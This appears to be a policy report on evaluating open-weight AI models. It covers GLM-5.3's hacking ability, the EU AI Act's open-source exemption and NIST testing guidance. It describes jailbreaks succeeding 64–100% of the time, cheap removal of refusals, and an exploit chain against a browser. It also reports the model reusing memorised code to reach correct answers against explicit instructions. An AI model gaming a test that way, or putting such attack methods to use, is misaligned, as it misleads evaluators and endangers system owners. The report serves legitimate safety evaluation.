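CAISI judged GLM-5.3 to be clearly weaker than the best American models, while Anthropic found it almost as good as Mythos Preview at building attacks. The two findings are compatible because the best American models improved considerably between April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and August, when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3. CAISI put GLM-5.3's lag at about four months, which matches the gap between those dates.

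Anthropic also set 100 tasks based on open-source projects, in which the model had to take full control of a program. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 scored zero. According to Vonk, Anthropic interprets this as crossing a threshold. Four successes against none is rather weak evidence, because if two equally good models had four successes between them, all four would come from the newer one about one time in 16. The Japanese institute's results support the claim more firmly, since GLM-5.3 reached the highest stage of ExploitBench for eight flaws and GLM-5.2 did so for none.

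Epoch AI's estimate is less favourable to GLM-5.3. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found that the model's overall hacking score matched those of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. That would place it near the leading models of January or February, about where the British and American institutes had placed GLM-5.2.

The choice of benchmarks may explain the disagreement. GLM-5.3 improved far more at some kinds of hacking than at others. In Z.ai's results, its CyberGym score rose only from 77.2% to 84.5%, while its ExploitBench score more than doubled. An index weighted towards finding flaws would show less progress than one focused on exploiting them. CAISI's shorter lag is probably the safer one to plan around for defenders worried about working attacks.

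Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from further training. CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 covered the version Z.ai had published, but by mid-August Z.ai had more than doubled the ExploitBench score. Few outsiders could match Z.ai's training methods or computing power. Still, a test of an open-weight model as released can greatly understate what a well-funded organisation could turn it into. In hacking, the gain from further training was much larger than OpenAI had found with gpt-oss a year earlier.

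### Longer attacks and remembered code

Irregular sells security evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in demand for them. It ran the published version of GLM-5.3 on its own *CyScenarioBench*, a set of scenarios in which the model has to plan an attack with many interdependent stages. Irregular based the scenarios on real incidents.

GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In these runs it moved from a compromised application into internal services, coordinated several machines and repaired its own scripts when they failed. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular first saw this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. That gap is twice the lag CAISI estimated. The UK AI Security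 Institute had also found a longer lag on simulated networks than on short tasks when it tested GLM-5.2.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate Irregular assessment, but AsiaOne notes that the tests were not identical. Completing a scenario "at least once" is also a generous standard, because it shows that GLM-5.3 can complete an attack but not how reliably.

Irregular's other tests raise doubts about what hacking benchmarks measure. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code memorised in training. A model that has memorised the original file can detect what has changed without analysing the program. This recall sometimes gave GLM-5.3 an early clue and sometimes only confirmed what it had already found.

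Z.ai restricted internet access during its CyberGym and ExploitBench tests and removed the history of code changes from the CyberGym tasks, but GLM-5.3 could still rely on memory. The Japanese institute gives a similar warning about ExploitBench. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too, so the problem does not necessarily make GLM-5.3 look better relative to them.

Other evidence also suggests that GLM-5.3 can find flaws it has never seen. An Anthropic researcher gave it a local copy of a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. This single session doesn't establish a success rate, but the model is unlikely to have memorised the flaws, since nobody had published them.

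In another test, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers. This should concern a company that wants to give the model access to its systems, even a company with no interest in hacking. A test that checks only the final answer would have counted those runs as successes.

### Safeguards that the public bodies did not test

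Fasano and colleagues tested three simple ways around GLM-5.3's safeguards in a simulated world, with 50 attempts for each variant. Success rates ranged from 64% to 100%, depending on the technique. None of the techniques succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards in place.

Anthropic could try only one of the three techniques on Claude through its public service, because the other two need a kind of access that it does not give customers. As in CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, the comparison reflects what the public can get from each model more than how well each company trained its model to refuse.

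Anthropic also tested a copy of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. The original refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, while the altered copy refused between 2% and 12% and scored no lower on science questions. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on the alteration and estimated that an experienced team would need about $1,200. The public therefore has results from an altered version of a leading open-weight model, but they come from a competitor and not from CAISI or the Japanese institute.

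Irregular found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks it was given, perhaps because the tasks had no stated harmful purpose. GLM-5.2 had shown the same pattern in CAISI's tests.

Vonk points out that Anthropic profits if readers conclude that closed models are safer. Anthropic's description of a release "without meaningful safeguards" also omits the two weeks Z.ai spent on safeguards. But NIST had given the same warning about GLM-5.2 in July, so the main point doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic.

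A public body would be better placed to repeat the safeguard tests because it has no competing product to sell. CAISI had tested GLM-5.2's refusals and its resistance to hijacking, but the published accounts of its GLM-5.3 assessment mention only hacking ability. A buyer cannot tell from these accounts whether GLM-5.3 is as hard to hijack as GLM-5.2 appeared to be, or whether it answers more dangerous questions about biology. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular seems to have answered these questions.

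### What a government can still do after release

Neither CAISI nor the Japanese institute could change the weights that people had already downloaded. Z.ai's Hugging Face page shows 410,074 downloads in one month, as well as three fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones. The download count does not measure how many people use the model. Vonk notes that the 753-billion-parameter model needs data-centre equipment, although anyone can rent that.

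The Japanese institute tried to make its late assessment useful by turning it into advice on which software flaws to fix first. Security staff usually have more flaws than they have time to fix. They already rely on ratings of technical severity, lists of flaws that criminals are exploiting, and forecasts of which they will exploit soon, but none of these records what a particular AI model can do with a flaw.

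The institute proposes a method called AI-MEVIS that adds that information. When a model shows a new ability, an organisation would first check the submitted code and the logs to confirm which weakness the model actually used. It would then check whether it runs the affected version of the software, whether outsiders can reach that software and whether it has installed the patch. It would decide how urgent the flaw is only after these checks.

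This idea is practical, but the institute has not tested whether it leads to better decisions. The institute also warns against delaying a repair just because a model failed to exploit the flaw, since an attacker could give the same model better tools. The results come from V8 running on its own. A complete browser has other protections, so taking control of V8 would not by itself give an attacker control of the computer.

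The cost figures may be just as useful to defenders. The institute estimated that running GLM-5.3 on all 41 flaws cost $679 at advertised prices. That is about $97 for each of the seven attacks that ran code of the model's choice. 日本時事新聞 adds that the runs took about 74 hours in total. An organisation that waits a month to install a browser update can no longer assume that attackers will need scarce experts to exploit the flaw in the meantime.

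A later assessment can also correct claims by interested parties. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills close to those of the best models would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Z.ai was promoting GLM-5.3 as a tool for defenders. Without the assessments by CAISI and the Japanese institute, the public would have had to rely on figures from Z.ai, its rivals and a commercial tester.

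But the best opportunity came before 28 August. UK AISI and CAISI had tested Kimi K3 as a hosted service in July, before Moonshot published the weights, and they might have been able to do the same with GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* lists subscriptions and prices for the service Z.ai offered before it published the weights, although Reuters described early access as limited to selected partners. If UK AISI and CAISI had run a joint test in those two weeks, they could at least have told operators of important networks what to expect, and Z.ai could still have postponed the release.

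Anthropic ended its analysis by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. A Chinese model can be tested before its weights are public only if the developer offers a hosted version first or agrees to share the weights privately. The US government could more easily arrange early access to an equally capable American model, but its testing scheme reportedly exempts open-weight models.

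## The EU AI Act's rules for open-source models

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models but exempts the developers of most open-source models from some paperwork. Unlike the reported American exemption, this one does not cover the most powerful models, whose developers must evaluate them.

A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that can only do one job, such as transcribing speech, does not count. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

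### Duties that open-source developers escape

*Article 53* of the EU AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models four main duties and exempts open-source developers from two. Open-source developers don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or prepare information for companies that build products on the model. They still need a policy for complying with EU copyright law and must publish a summary of the training data. Under another article, open-source developers based outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there.

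| Duty | Closed model without systemic risk | Open-source model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
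| Evaluating the model, reducing risks, reporting serious incidents and preventing theft | No | No | Yes |

The technical documentation matters most for testing, because it must describe the developer's tests and their results. The developer of an ordinary closed model doesn't have to run any particular test, but it must record the tests it ran and give the results to the EU AI Office on request. An open-source developer doesn't have to keep this record.

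The European Commission justifies the exemption by saying that open models help research and business, and that a developer that publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model has already made it fairly transparent. The copyright duties remain because the weights reveal little about the training data. By the same logic, the duty to report test results could remain, since the weights don't show what the developer tested. Outsiders can run their own tests, but they have to pay for them and may set them up badly, as the Japanese institute did at first with GLM-5.3.

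### Why publishing the weights is not enough

An open-weight model is open-source in EU law only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute it. If the licence withholds any of these rights, the developer has the same duties as the developer of a closed model.

A licence does not count as open-source under the guidelines if it limits the model to research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires companies with many users to get extra permission. Meta's Llama licences require this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users, so Llama is open-weight but would not count as open-source. An open-source licence can still require users to credit the developer or to share their own versions on the same terms. It can also forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, as long as the restriction is proportionate and doesn't single out particular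 groups.

To keep the exemption, the developer cannot charge for the model, make users buy support, or offer the model only on a website with paid advertisements. Collecting users' personal data generally counts as payment too. Optional paid services are allowed, so a company such as DeepSeek can sell access to a hosted copy as long as the weights are free to download and use.

The EU's legal definition of open source is looser on training data than the one the UK AI Security Institute uses. EU law requires only a summary of the data, while the Institute's definition requires the data itself to be freely available.

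### How the 10²⁵ threshold works

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act links to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts.

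The exemption is based on transparency, which is a poor reason to excuse a developer from checking whether a model could help someone attack a power network. Publishing the weights may even increase the risk of such an attack.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the 10²⁵ threshold. However, many large open-weight models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count in the estimate. A model with 750 billion parameters that uses 40 billion per token needs about 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 30 trillion tokens, which is under the threshold even though the model is more than seven times larger.

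Developers must also count later fine-tuning and the computing they use to generate private training data, including data they throw away. When a new model learns from an older one, a technique called distillation, they don't have to count the older model's training. A developer could therefore use a powerful older model to train a strong new one that stays under the threshold. The European Commission also accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, so a developer could honestly report 8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, for a model slightly above it.

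A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the threshold. Because developers plan their computing in advance, the notice may be due before training starts. For an open-weight model, this could give the AI Office months of warning before anyone can download it.

The developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must provide the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that safeguards have removed the risk. This rule is especially sensible for open-weight models, since users can remove the safeguards.

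The standard for "most advanced" rises as models improve, so the developer of a dangerous open-weight model that trails the leading models might successfully argue that the rules don't apply to it. The reported American term "state-of-the-art" may cause the same problem.

### The evaluations the Act requires

Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them with standardised methods and up-to-date tools, including adversarial testing, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test advanced models.

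The full text is available on an unofficial website run by one of the chapter's vice-chairs, Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*. Developers who sign must assess at least four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- large-scale hacking
- loss of human control over the model
- manipulation of people on a large scale.

This is broader than any of the American or British assessments of individual open-weight models.

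The evaluators need enough time, computing power and access to do the work properly, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most risks, which is longer than CAISI took for its whole assessment of GLM-5.2. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already judged safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

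The developer reports the results to the AI Office by the time it releases the model, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's answers from each relevant test. The AI Office can allow a delay of up to 15 working days if the developer sends an interim report first. The full results for an open-weight model could therefore arrive after the public has downloaded it. The public gets only a summary, and only when publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

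The developer runs or arranges the tests and decides whether the results are good enough to release the model. It does not need the Commission's approval.

### When the weights will be public

Several of the Code's rules affect open-weight models differently, though it has no separate tests for them. Developers must try at least as hard to bring out a model's dangerous abilities as the people likely to misuse it would. They must also check whether its safeguards survive attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they plan to release the model. An open-weight developer that tested only whether the original model refuses harmful requests would probably not meet these requirements. OpenAI's experiment on an altered copy of gpt-oss is close to what the Code describes.

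If the risks are too high, one suggested response is to keep the weights private at first, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. After publishing the weights, the developer has to keep looking for signs of harm in places such as software repositories and public forums, although it will miss much of what people do on private machines.

Developers must protect the weights from theft until they publish them. The duty does not apply to a model less capable than one people can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

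### Which developers have signed

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole Code. They include several makers of open-weight models: Mistral AI, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM, Cohere and Black Forest Labs. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are not on the list, so it includes none of the developers of the Chinese open-weight models that CAISI has assessed. Nvidia and Meta are not on it either. The trade news site PPC Land reported in July 2025 that Meta would not sign.

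Developers that have not signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice have the same legal duties as signatories, but must show compliance by other means. The European Commission warns that they may get more requests for information and for access to their models. A signature is also weak evidence that a developer has tested its open-weight models well, because the Code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Mistral AI or IBM could sign the Code and publish many smaller models without running any of the evaluations in that chapter.

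### Who is responsible for an altered copy

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's duties if the change significantly affects the model's abilities, range of uses or systemic risk. As a practical test, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

The 750-billion-parameter model described above took 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the limit is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²⁴. Retraining it on 300 million tokens, about as much biology text as *Deep Ignorance* used to try to restore missing knowledge, would take about 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10⁸) = 7.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or one 33,000th of the limit. Reaching the limit would take 10 trillion tokens and cost about $5 million, assuming each processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $3 an hour.

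If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took to train, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach these limits.

The rule protects thousands of people who adapt models for harmless purposes, such as university researchers who train one on medical Portuguese. But the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much more dangerous it has become, since removing its refusals takes very little. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the European Commission could in theory treat the removal of refusals as a significant change, though it says in its FAQ that it expects most fine-tuning to create no new duties.

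The original developer of a systemic-risk model should at least account for small modifications in its tests. If the original model is below the systemic-risk threshold, the Act does not require anyone to evaluate it or a modified copy.

The rule is different when developers modify their own models. The Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large initial training run as the same model. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so they would probably count as one model under EU law, even though their hacking abilities differ. If that model has systemic risk, Z.ai has to keep assessing it as it changes.

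### How the rules reach developers outside the EU

The Act applies to any developer that makes a model available in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Uploading the weights to a public site where people in the EU can download them counts as making the model available. The developer remains responsible, not the site that hosts the files.

A foreign developer can avoid its duties under the Act by clearly prohibiting distribution and use of the model in the EU. If a European company builds the model into a product anyway, it takes on the developer's duties. This would be a serious burden if the model had systemic risk, because the company would have to evaluate a model it did not train.

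Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The duties already apply to newer models.

Enforcement will be harder against a company with no offices or sales in Europe. The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it may struggle to collect a fine from a company in China. The open-source exemption makes enforcement slightly harder, because a Chinese developer whose open-source model is below the systemic-risk threshold doesn't need a representative in the EU. The AI Office may therefore have nobody there to contact.

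### The AI Office's power to run its own tests

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to evaluate models itself. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, it can do so only to check whether a developer is complying, if the information it has obtained is insufficient, or to investigate the risks of a systemic-risk model. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations.

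The rules for these evaluations took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm CMS wrote of an earlier draft that the Commission might demand access to source code, weights and the servers that run a model. The Commission hardly needs this power to study weights that are already public, but it would be more useful for obtaining weights before publication, or versions and training records the developer has kept private. Stan (2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release (*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

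The second ground does not apply to most open-weight models below the threshold. The AI Office could still download and test such a model, as CAISI does, and the Commission could use the results to decide whether to designate it as a systemic risk.

Staffing may limit how much of this happens. In July, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people. A year earlier, in a statement on Zacherl's site, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 people for the AI Office's safety unit. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resources of its enforcement.

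The Commission does not appear to have taken any public enforcement step against the developer of an open-weight model. The cases in the news concern closed models. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commission's research arm has published six studies of methods and benchmarks that could shape enforcement, according to MLex's *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies*. However, there is no known benchmark or tender specifically for open-weight models.

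EU agencies are nevertheless testing Chinese open-weight models on secure infrastructure, as Ofonagoro (2026) reported in October in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*. Chang (2026), in *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models*, described the tests as part of the EU's response to cybersecurity threats, meant to establish what different technologies can and cannot do. Neither describes the tests as enforcement of the AI Act. The agencies may only want to know whether the models are safe and useful enough for their own defence. They don't seem to have published any results, so the tests do not yet help companies choose a model.

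### The amendments of July 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The official text of Article 53 shows no changes, so the open-source exemption from its documentation duties remains the same.

The amendments do affect who supervises products built on a model. According to the European Parliament's summary, the AI Office is now generally the only supervisor when one company or corporate group makes both the model and the product. If Z.ai offers a chatbot based on GLM-5.3, the AI Office would normally supervise both. If an unrelated European firm downloads the weights and builds its own chatbot, national authorities would usually supervise the chatbot. Open-weight models are especially likely to end up in products made by unrelated firms, so supervision of those products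 may be divided among many authorities.

### Is the exemption too wide?

Supporters of the exemption can argue that a volunteer group that gives a model away has no income to pay for lawyers and paperwork. It also can't know who will build on the model, or answer every company's questions. The rules are already complicated. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a community guide, draws on the Act, the Code and the guidelines to help developers work out whether they have any duties. If publishing a small model became legally risky, some developers would probably stop, and researchers would lose models they can examine freely.

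This is a good argument for sparing small groups, but the exemption depends on the licence and the amount of training, not on the developer's size or income, so a large company can use it too. A critic could also point to the 750-billion-parameter example, which is below the threshold but could be very good at hacking. Unless the Commission designated the model, its developer would have no duty to test it or to record any tests that were run.

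The threshold can also be too strict. The chairs and vice-chairs warned in their statement on Zacherl's site that hundreds of models could exceed 10²⁵ operations within a few years, although they had written the chapter for about five to 15 developers. An open-source developer could then lose the exemption for a model far behind the leading ones. They suggested raising the threshold or considering a model's abilities as well as its training.

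A threshold based partly on a model's abilities would address both complaints, but someone would have to measure those abilities first. For open-weight models, the AI Office could do this once the weights are public, or require a few inexpensive tests before release. A more modest change would be to keep the exemption and ask open-source developers to publish the results of any safety tests they have already run. This would be little extra work for developers, and users could see when a developer had run none.

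## Written standards from NIST and the International Network

The EU's Code of Practice is written for developers of the most powerful models. Most other evaluators work from voluntary guidance. NIST has written several documents on testing AI, and the International Network, whose ten members include the American, British and Japanese institutes, published its own guidance in July 2026. Evaluators who follow these documents face three difficulties with open-weight models. They have to report how they ran the model, specify which of its many versions they tested, and find out how people use it after release, when the developer cannot see that use.

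### Advice for developers on misuse

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), known as AI 800-1, contains practical advice for developers who plan to publish their weights. The US AI Safety Institute released this second draft in January 2025, and NIST accepted comments until 15 March. President Trump revoked the executive order behind it that month. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes the second draft but no final version.

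Under the guidance, a developer should predict a model's dangerous abilities, measure them before release and decide whether the safeguards are good enough. NIST recommends bringing out those abilities with better prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning. If an attacker could put in more effort than the evaluators did, the developer should allow for the difference. Red teams should consider every level of access an attacker might have, up to the model's code and parameters. A developer that followed this advice would test an altered copy of its model, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

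NIST also suggests offering a model as a service before releasing its weights, because a developer has few ways to withdraw published weights. Moonshot AI and Z.ai released models in this order in 2026, though there is no sign that either was following NIST. The draft doesn't specify how long the service-only stage should last or what result should stop the developer from releasing the weights.

NIST also suggests a "margin of safety", a buffer for whatever attackers may learn about the model after its release. The buffer should be larger when the possible harm is more severe or less certain. Open weights are a strong reason for a large buffer, because attackers can keep improving a copy for years and the developer can't add safeguards to it. NIST gives no method for calculating the buffer, so two developers could read the same advice and reach opposite decisions.

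The guidance applies only to models with at least tens of billions of parameters, although NIST acknowledges that people can misuse smaller, specialised models too. This threshold excludes many altered copies, including many of the uncensored models that 10a Labs found.

### Reporting how the evaluator ran the model

The clearest instructions on serving configuration are in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It warns that the same model can have materially different abilities at two hosting companies, for example because one stores the weights less precisely or lets the model read less text at once. It advises evaluators to record which host they used and everything they know about its setup, and to keep full logs, the settings and the exact version of the test code.

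The network considers faulty setups a particular risk for evaluators who run a model themselves. It lists compressed weights, software bugs and wrongly formatted prompts as possible causes. It recommends trying the model on a few questions first, comparing the results with published scores and investigating any large difference.

The network recommends running the check on an "exploratory" set of, for example, two to five questions, which is too few to catch a faulty copy reliably. Suppose the developer reports a score of 90% and the evaluator's faulty copy would score only 80%. That copy would still answer all five questions correctly about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A full run of GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, would usually reveal a ten-point drop. CAISI made that kind of check when it tested V4 Pro.

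A bigger limitation is that the guidance covers only automated tests of ability that use existing benchmarks. The network leaves out tests of refusals and other safeguards, and it refers readers elsewhere for problems specific to testing agents, although it notes that many of its practices apply to agents too. Most published government tests of open-weight models involve agents or safeguards. ExploitBench and the cyber ranges test agents, and CAISI's 30 malicious requests test refusals. GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics benchmarks fit the guidance well, but they measure less worrying abilities.

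The network built its guidance on AI 800-2, NIST's draft on benchmark evaluations, and was still citing the initial draft in July. It took three principles from NIST: results should be comparable, test conditions should resemble real use, and evaluators should control costs. Because the first two can conflict, the network recommends scoring every model's answers in the same way but allowing different prompts and settings when the aim is to find out what each model can do. These choices can affect scores. GLM-5.2, for example, did worse in mathematics when CAISI left out a recommended answer format.

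NIST wrote AI 800-2 mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or test AI. The draft's three parts cover choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. It draws on CAISI's experience evaluating models with leading American AI organisations. CAISI's best-known partners mostly sell closed models, so people who run downloaded models could have contributed a lot before the comment period ended on 31 March 2026.

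### How statistics could separate the model from the host

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-3, could help evaluators measure the effect of a particular host. It argues for generalised linear mixed models, which are equations that estimate the chance of a correct answer from several influences at once and can treat a benchmark's questions as a sample from a larger population. NIST tried the approach on 22 leading models and three benchmarks, and found that in many cases it measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

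CAISI's item response theory uses an equation of the same family, in which the log-odds of success equal the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. An evaluator who ran one open-weight model on several hosts could add a term for the host:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty + effect of the host

If a faulty host had an effect of −0.5, the chance of solving an easy question would fall from 90% to about 85%, and the chance of solving a harder one from 50% to about 38%. A check on easy questions would therefore understate the fault's effect on scores for difficult tasks. In the equation, the host affects every question equally, which would be wrong if, for example, the fault appeared only in long tasks.

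This calculation works best for open-weight models because the evaluator can run the same files in several places. The developer of a closed model usually controls how and where it runs. AI 800-3 provides the statistical method, but evaluators would still have to choose the hosts and pay for the extra runs.

### Defining the version under test

The name "GLM-5.2" can refer to the original 16-bit weights, an 8-bit or 4-bit copy, or a version that someone else has fine-tuned. The network tells evaluators to record the model's version and state whether safeguards were on. It gives much fuller instructions for numbering versions of the test, but has no similar scheme for the model. In a test label such as "v1.0.0", evaluators change the first digit after a major redesign, the second after an addition and the third after a bug fix.

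Evaluators could identify a downloaded model exactly by publishing a cryptographic hash of its files, a short code calculated from their contents that changes if anyone alters even one weight. A company could then check that its copy matches the one the government tested. Harmless repackaging can also change the code, so a mismatch would justify a closer look but would not prove that anything was wrong.

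It is harder to decide when a test result for one version of a model still applies to another. The draft of AI 800-1 tells companies that adapt a model to start from the original developer's information and manage the risks of their own version. It also recommends measuring a model's abilities during training, after training and again once the model is part of a product. This procedure is workable for the original developer, but the draft doesn't specify which changes made by others should trigger a new test.

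A practical rule would treat abilities and safeguards differently. After compressing a model, a company could repeat a few ability tests and rely on the older assessment if the scores hardly changed. After fine-tuning it, the company should always repeat the refusal and hijacking tests, even if the abilities seem unchanged.

### Monitoring use that the developer cannot see

The developer of an open-weight model has no logs of its use on other people's computers, and so cannot search them for misuse as the developer of a closed model can. NIST's AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), surveys monitoring problems but contains no procedures. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops that CAISI held in April and May 2025, with more than 250 participants.

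Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories: whether a system works, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what large-scale effects it has. They mention open-weight models in the last category, as a barrier to tracking effects. One workshop participant called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". According to the literature they cite, there may also be no central organisation to do the monitoring, and reviewing how others use a model takes continuing resources.

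The other categories are easier for a company that runs its own copy of the model. It has all the logs, and nobody can change the model without its knowledge, whereas the provider of a closed model may update it at any time. Honest operators can therefore monitor open-weight models quite well, but operators who intend harm won't monitor themselves or report what they find.

The report also leaves out evidence of how models spread through society, which is some of the most useful. Rao and colleagues limit it to measurements of an AI system and whatever interacts with it directly. For an open-weight model, an outsider may be able to measure only download counts, the number of altered copies and which companies host it.

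In AI 800-1, NIST recommends that developers who publish weights set up a way for people to report misuse. They should also work with hosting sites to deal with copies made for harmful purposes, and ask those sites to watch for misuse and share what they learn. When developers can't reduce access to a model, NIST recommends that they use what they have learned in decisions about the next one.

These steps depend on cooperation from hosting sites, yet Hugging Face had flagged few of the uncensored models that *Consiglieres in the Shadow* identified. Hosting sites also can't see what happens after a download. Investigators who find AI-written malware may not be able to tell which model wrote it, and hostile users can easily remove watermarks from text, according to research that Rao and colleagues cite.

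NIST has since published key practices for incident readiness and response. Their title limits them to training and evaluation, so they appear to be more about accidents, such as the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026, than about misuse of a published model.

The table compares the three documents on the three difficulties.

| Difficulty | AI 800-1, on misuse | AI 800-4, on monitoring | The International Network's guidance |
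|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting how the evaluator ran the model | Mention: describe settings in enough detail for others to repeat the test | Nothing | Procedure: record the host and its setup, and compare results with published scores |
| Defining the version under test | Procedure for the original developer; mention of other people's altered copies | Mention: asks what should trigger a new test | Mention: record the version and whether safeguards were on |
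| Monitoring after release | Procedure, but it needs help from hosting sites | Mention: lists open weights as a barrier | Nothing |

### Measuring how much a model helps people

NIST's newest draft, SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, deals with uplift, meaning how much AI improves what people can do. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence". NIST is accepting comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

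An uplift study compares how people perform with and without access to an AI model. In an appendix to AI 800-1, NIST had already described three kinds for chemical and biological risks: studies where participants do computer-based tasks, studies where they work through a whole plan without carrying it out, and studies where they do safe experiments in a laboratory. NIST advises that participants have about as much expertise as the attackers the evaluator is concerned about, and enough time to learn to use the model. It also advises looking closely at the best performers, since a few people may gain a lot even when the average improvement is small.

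This evidence would be valuable for open-weight models. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 did not check whether the answers would help anyone. To collect it, the evaluator has to decide which version of the model to give participants. The original model's refusals may hide most of the help a determined person could obtain. Testing with an altered copy gives a result closer to what a skilled attacker would have, but it overstates the help available to someone who can't find or run such a copy.

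Testing both versions takes many people. If 20% of people complete a task without AI, a study needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%. Comparing no AI, the original and an altered copy would therefore take about 240 people, and no public body could do this for hundreds of versions.

NIST AI 800-1 suggests a cheaper method. If one model has already been through a laboratory study, a developer can compare a second model with it on related written questions. If the second model scores much lower, that is evidence it would help less. For an open-weight model, the evaluator should remove the refusals before comparing the models. Otherwise, a low score might only mean that the model declined to answer.

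Researchers can also keep a copy of an open-weight model and repeat the study years later, whereas the developer of a closed model might change or withdraw it before they finish.

### NIST's tests with private data

In July 2026 NIST also launched a testing programme called AI Technology Evaluation (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 27 July 2026). Its first round covers models that analyse images as well as text, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so text-only models can't take part.

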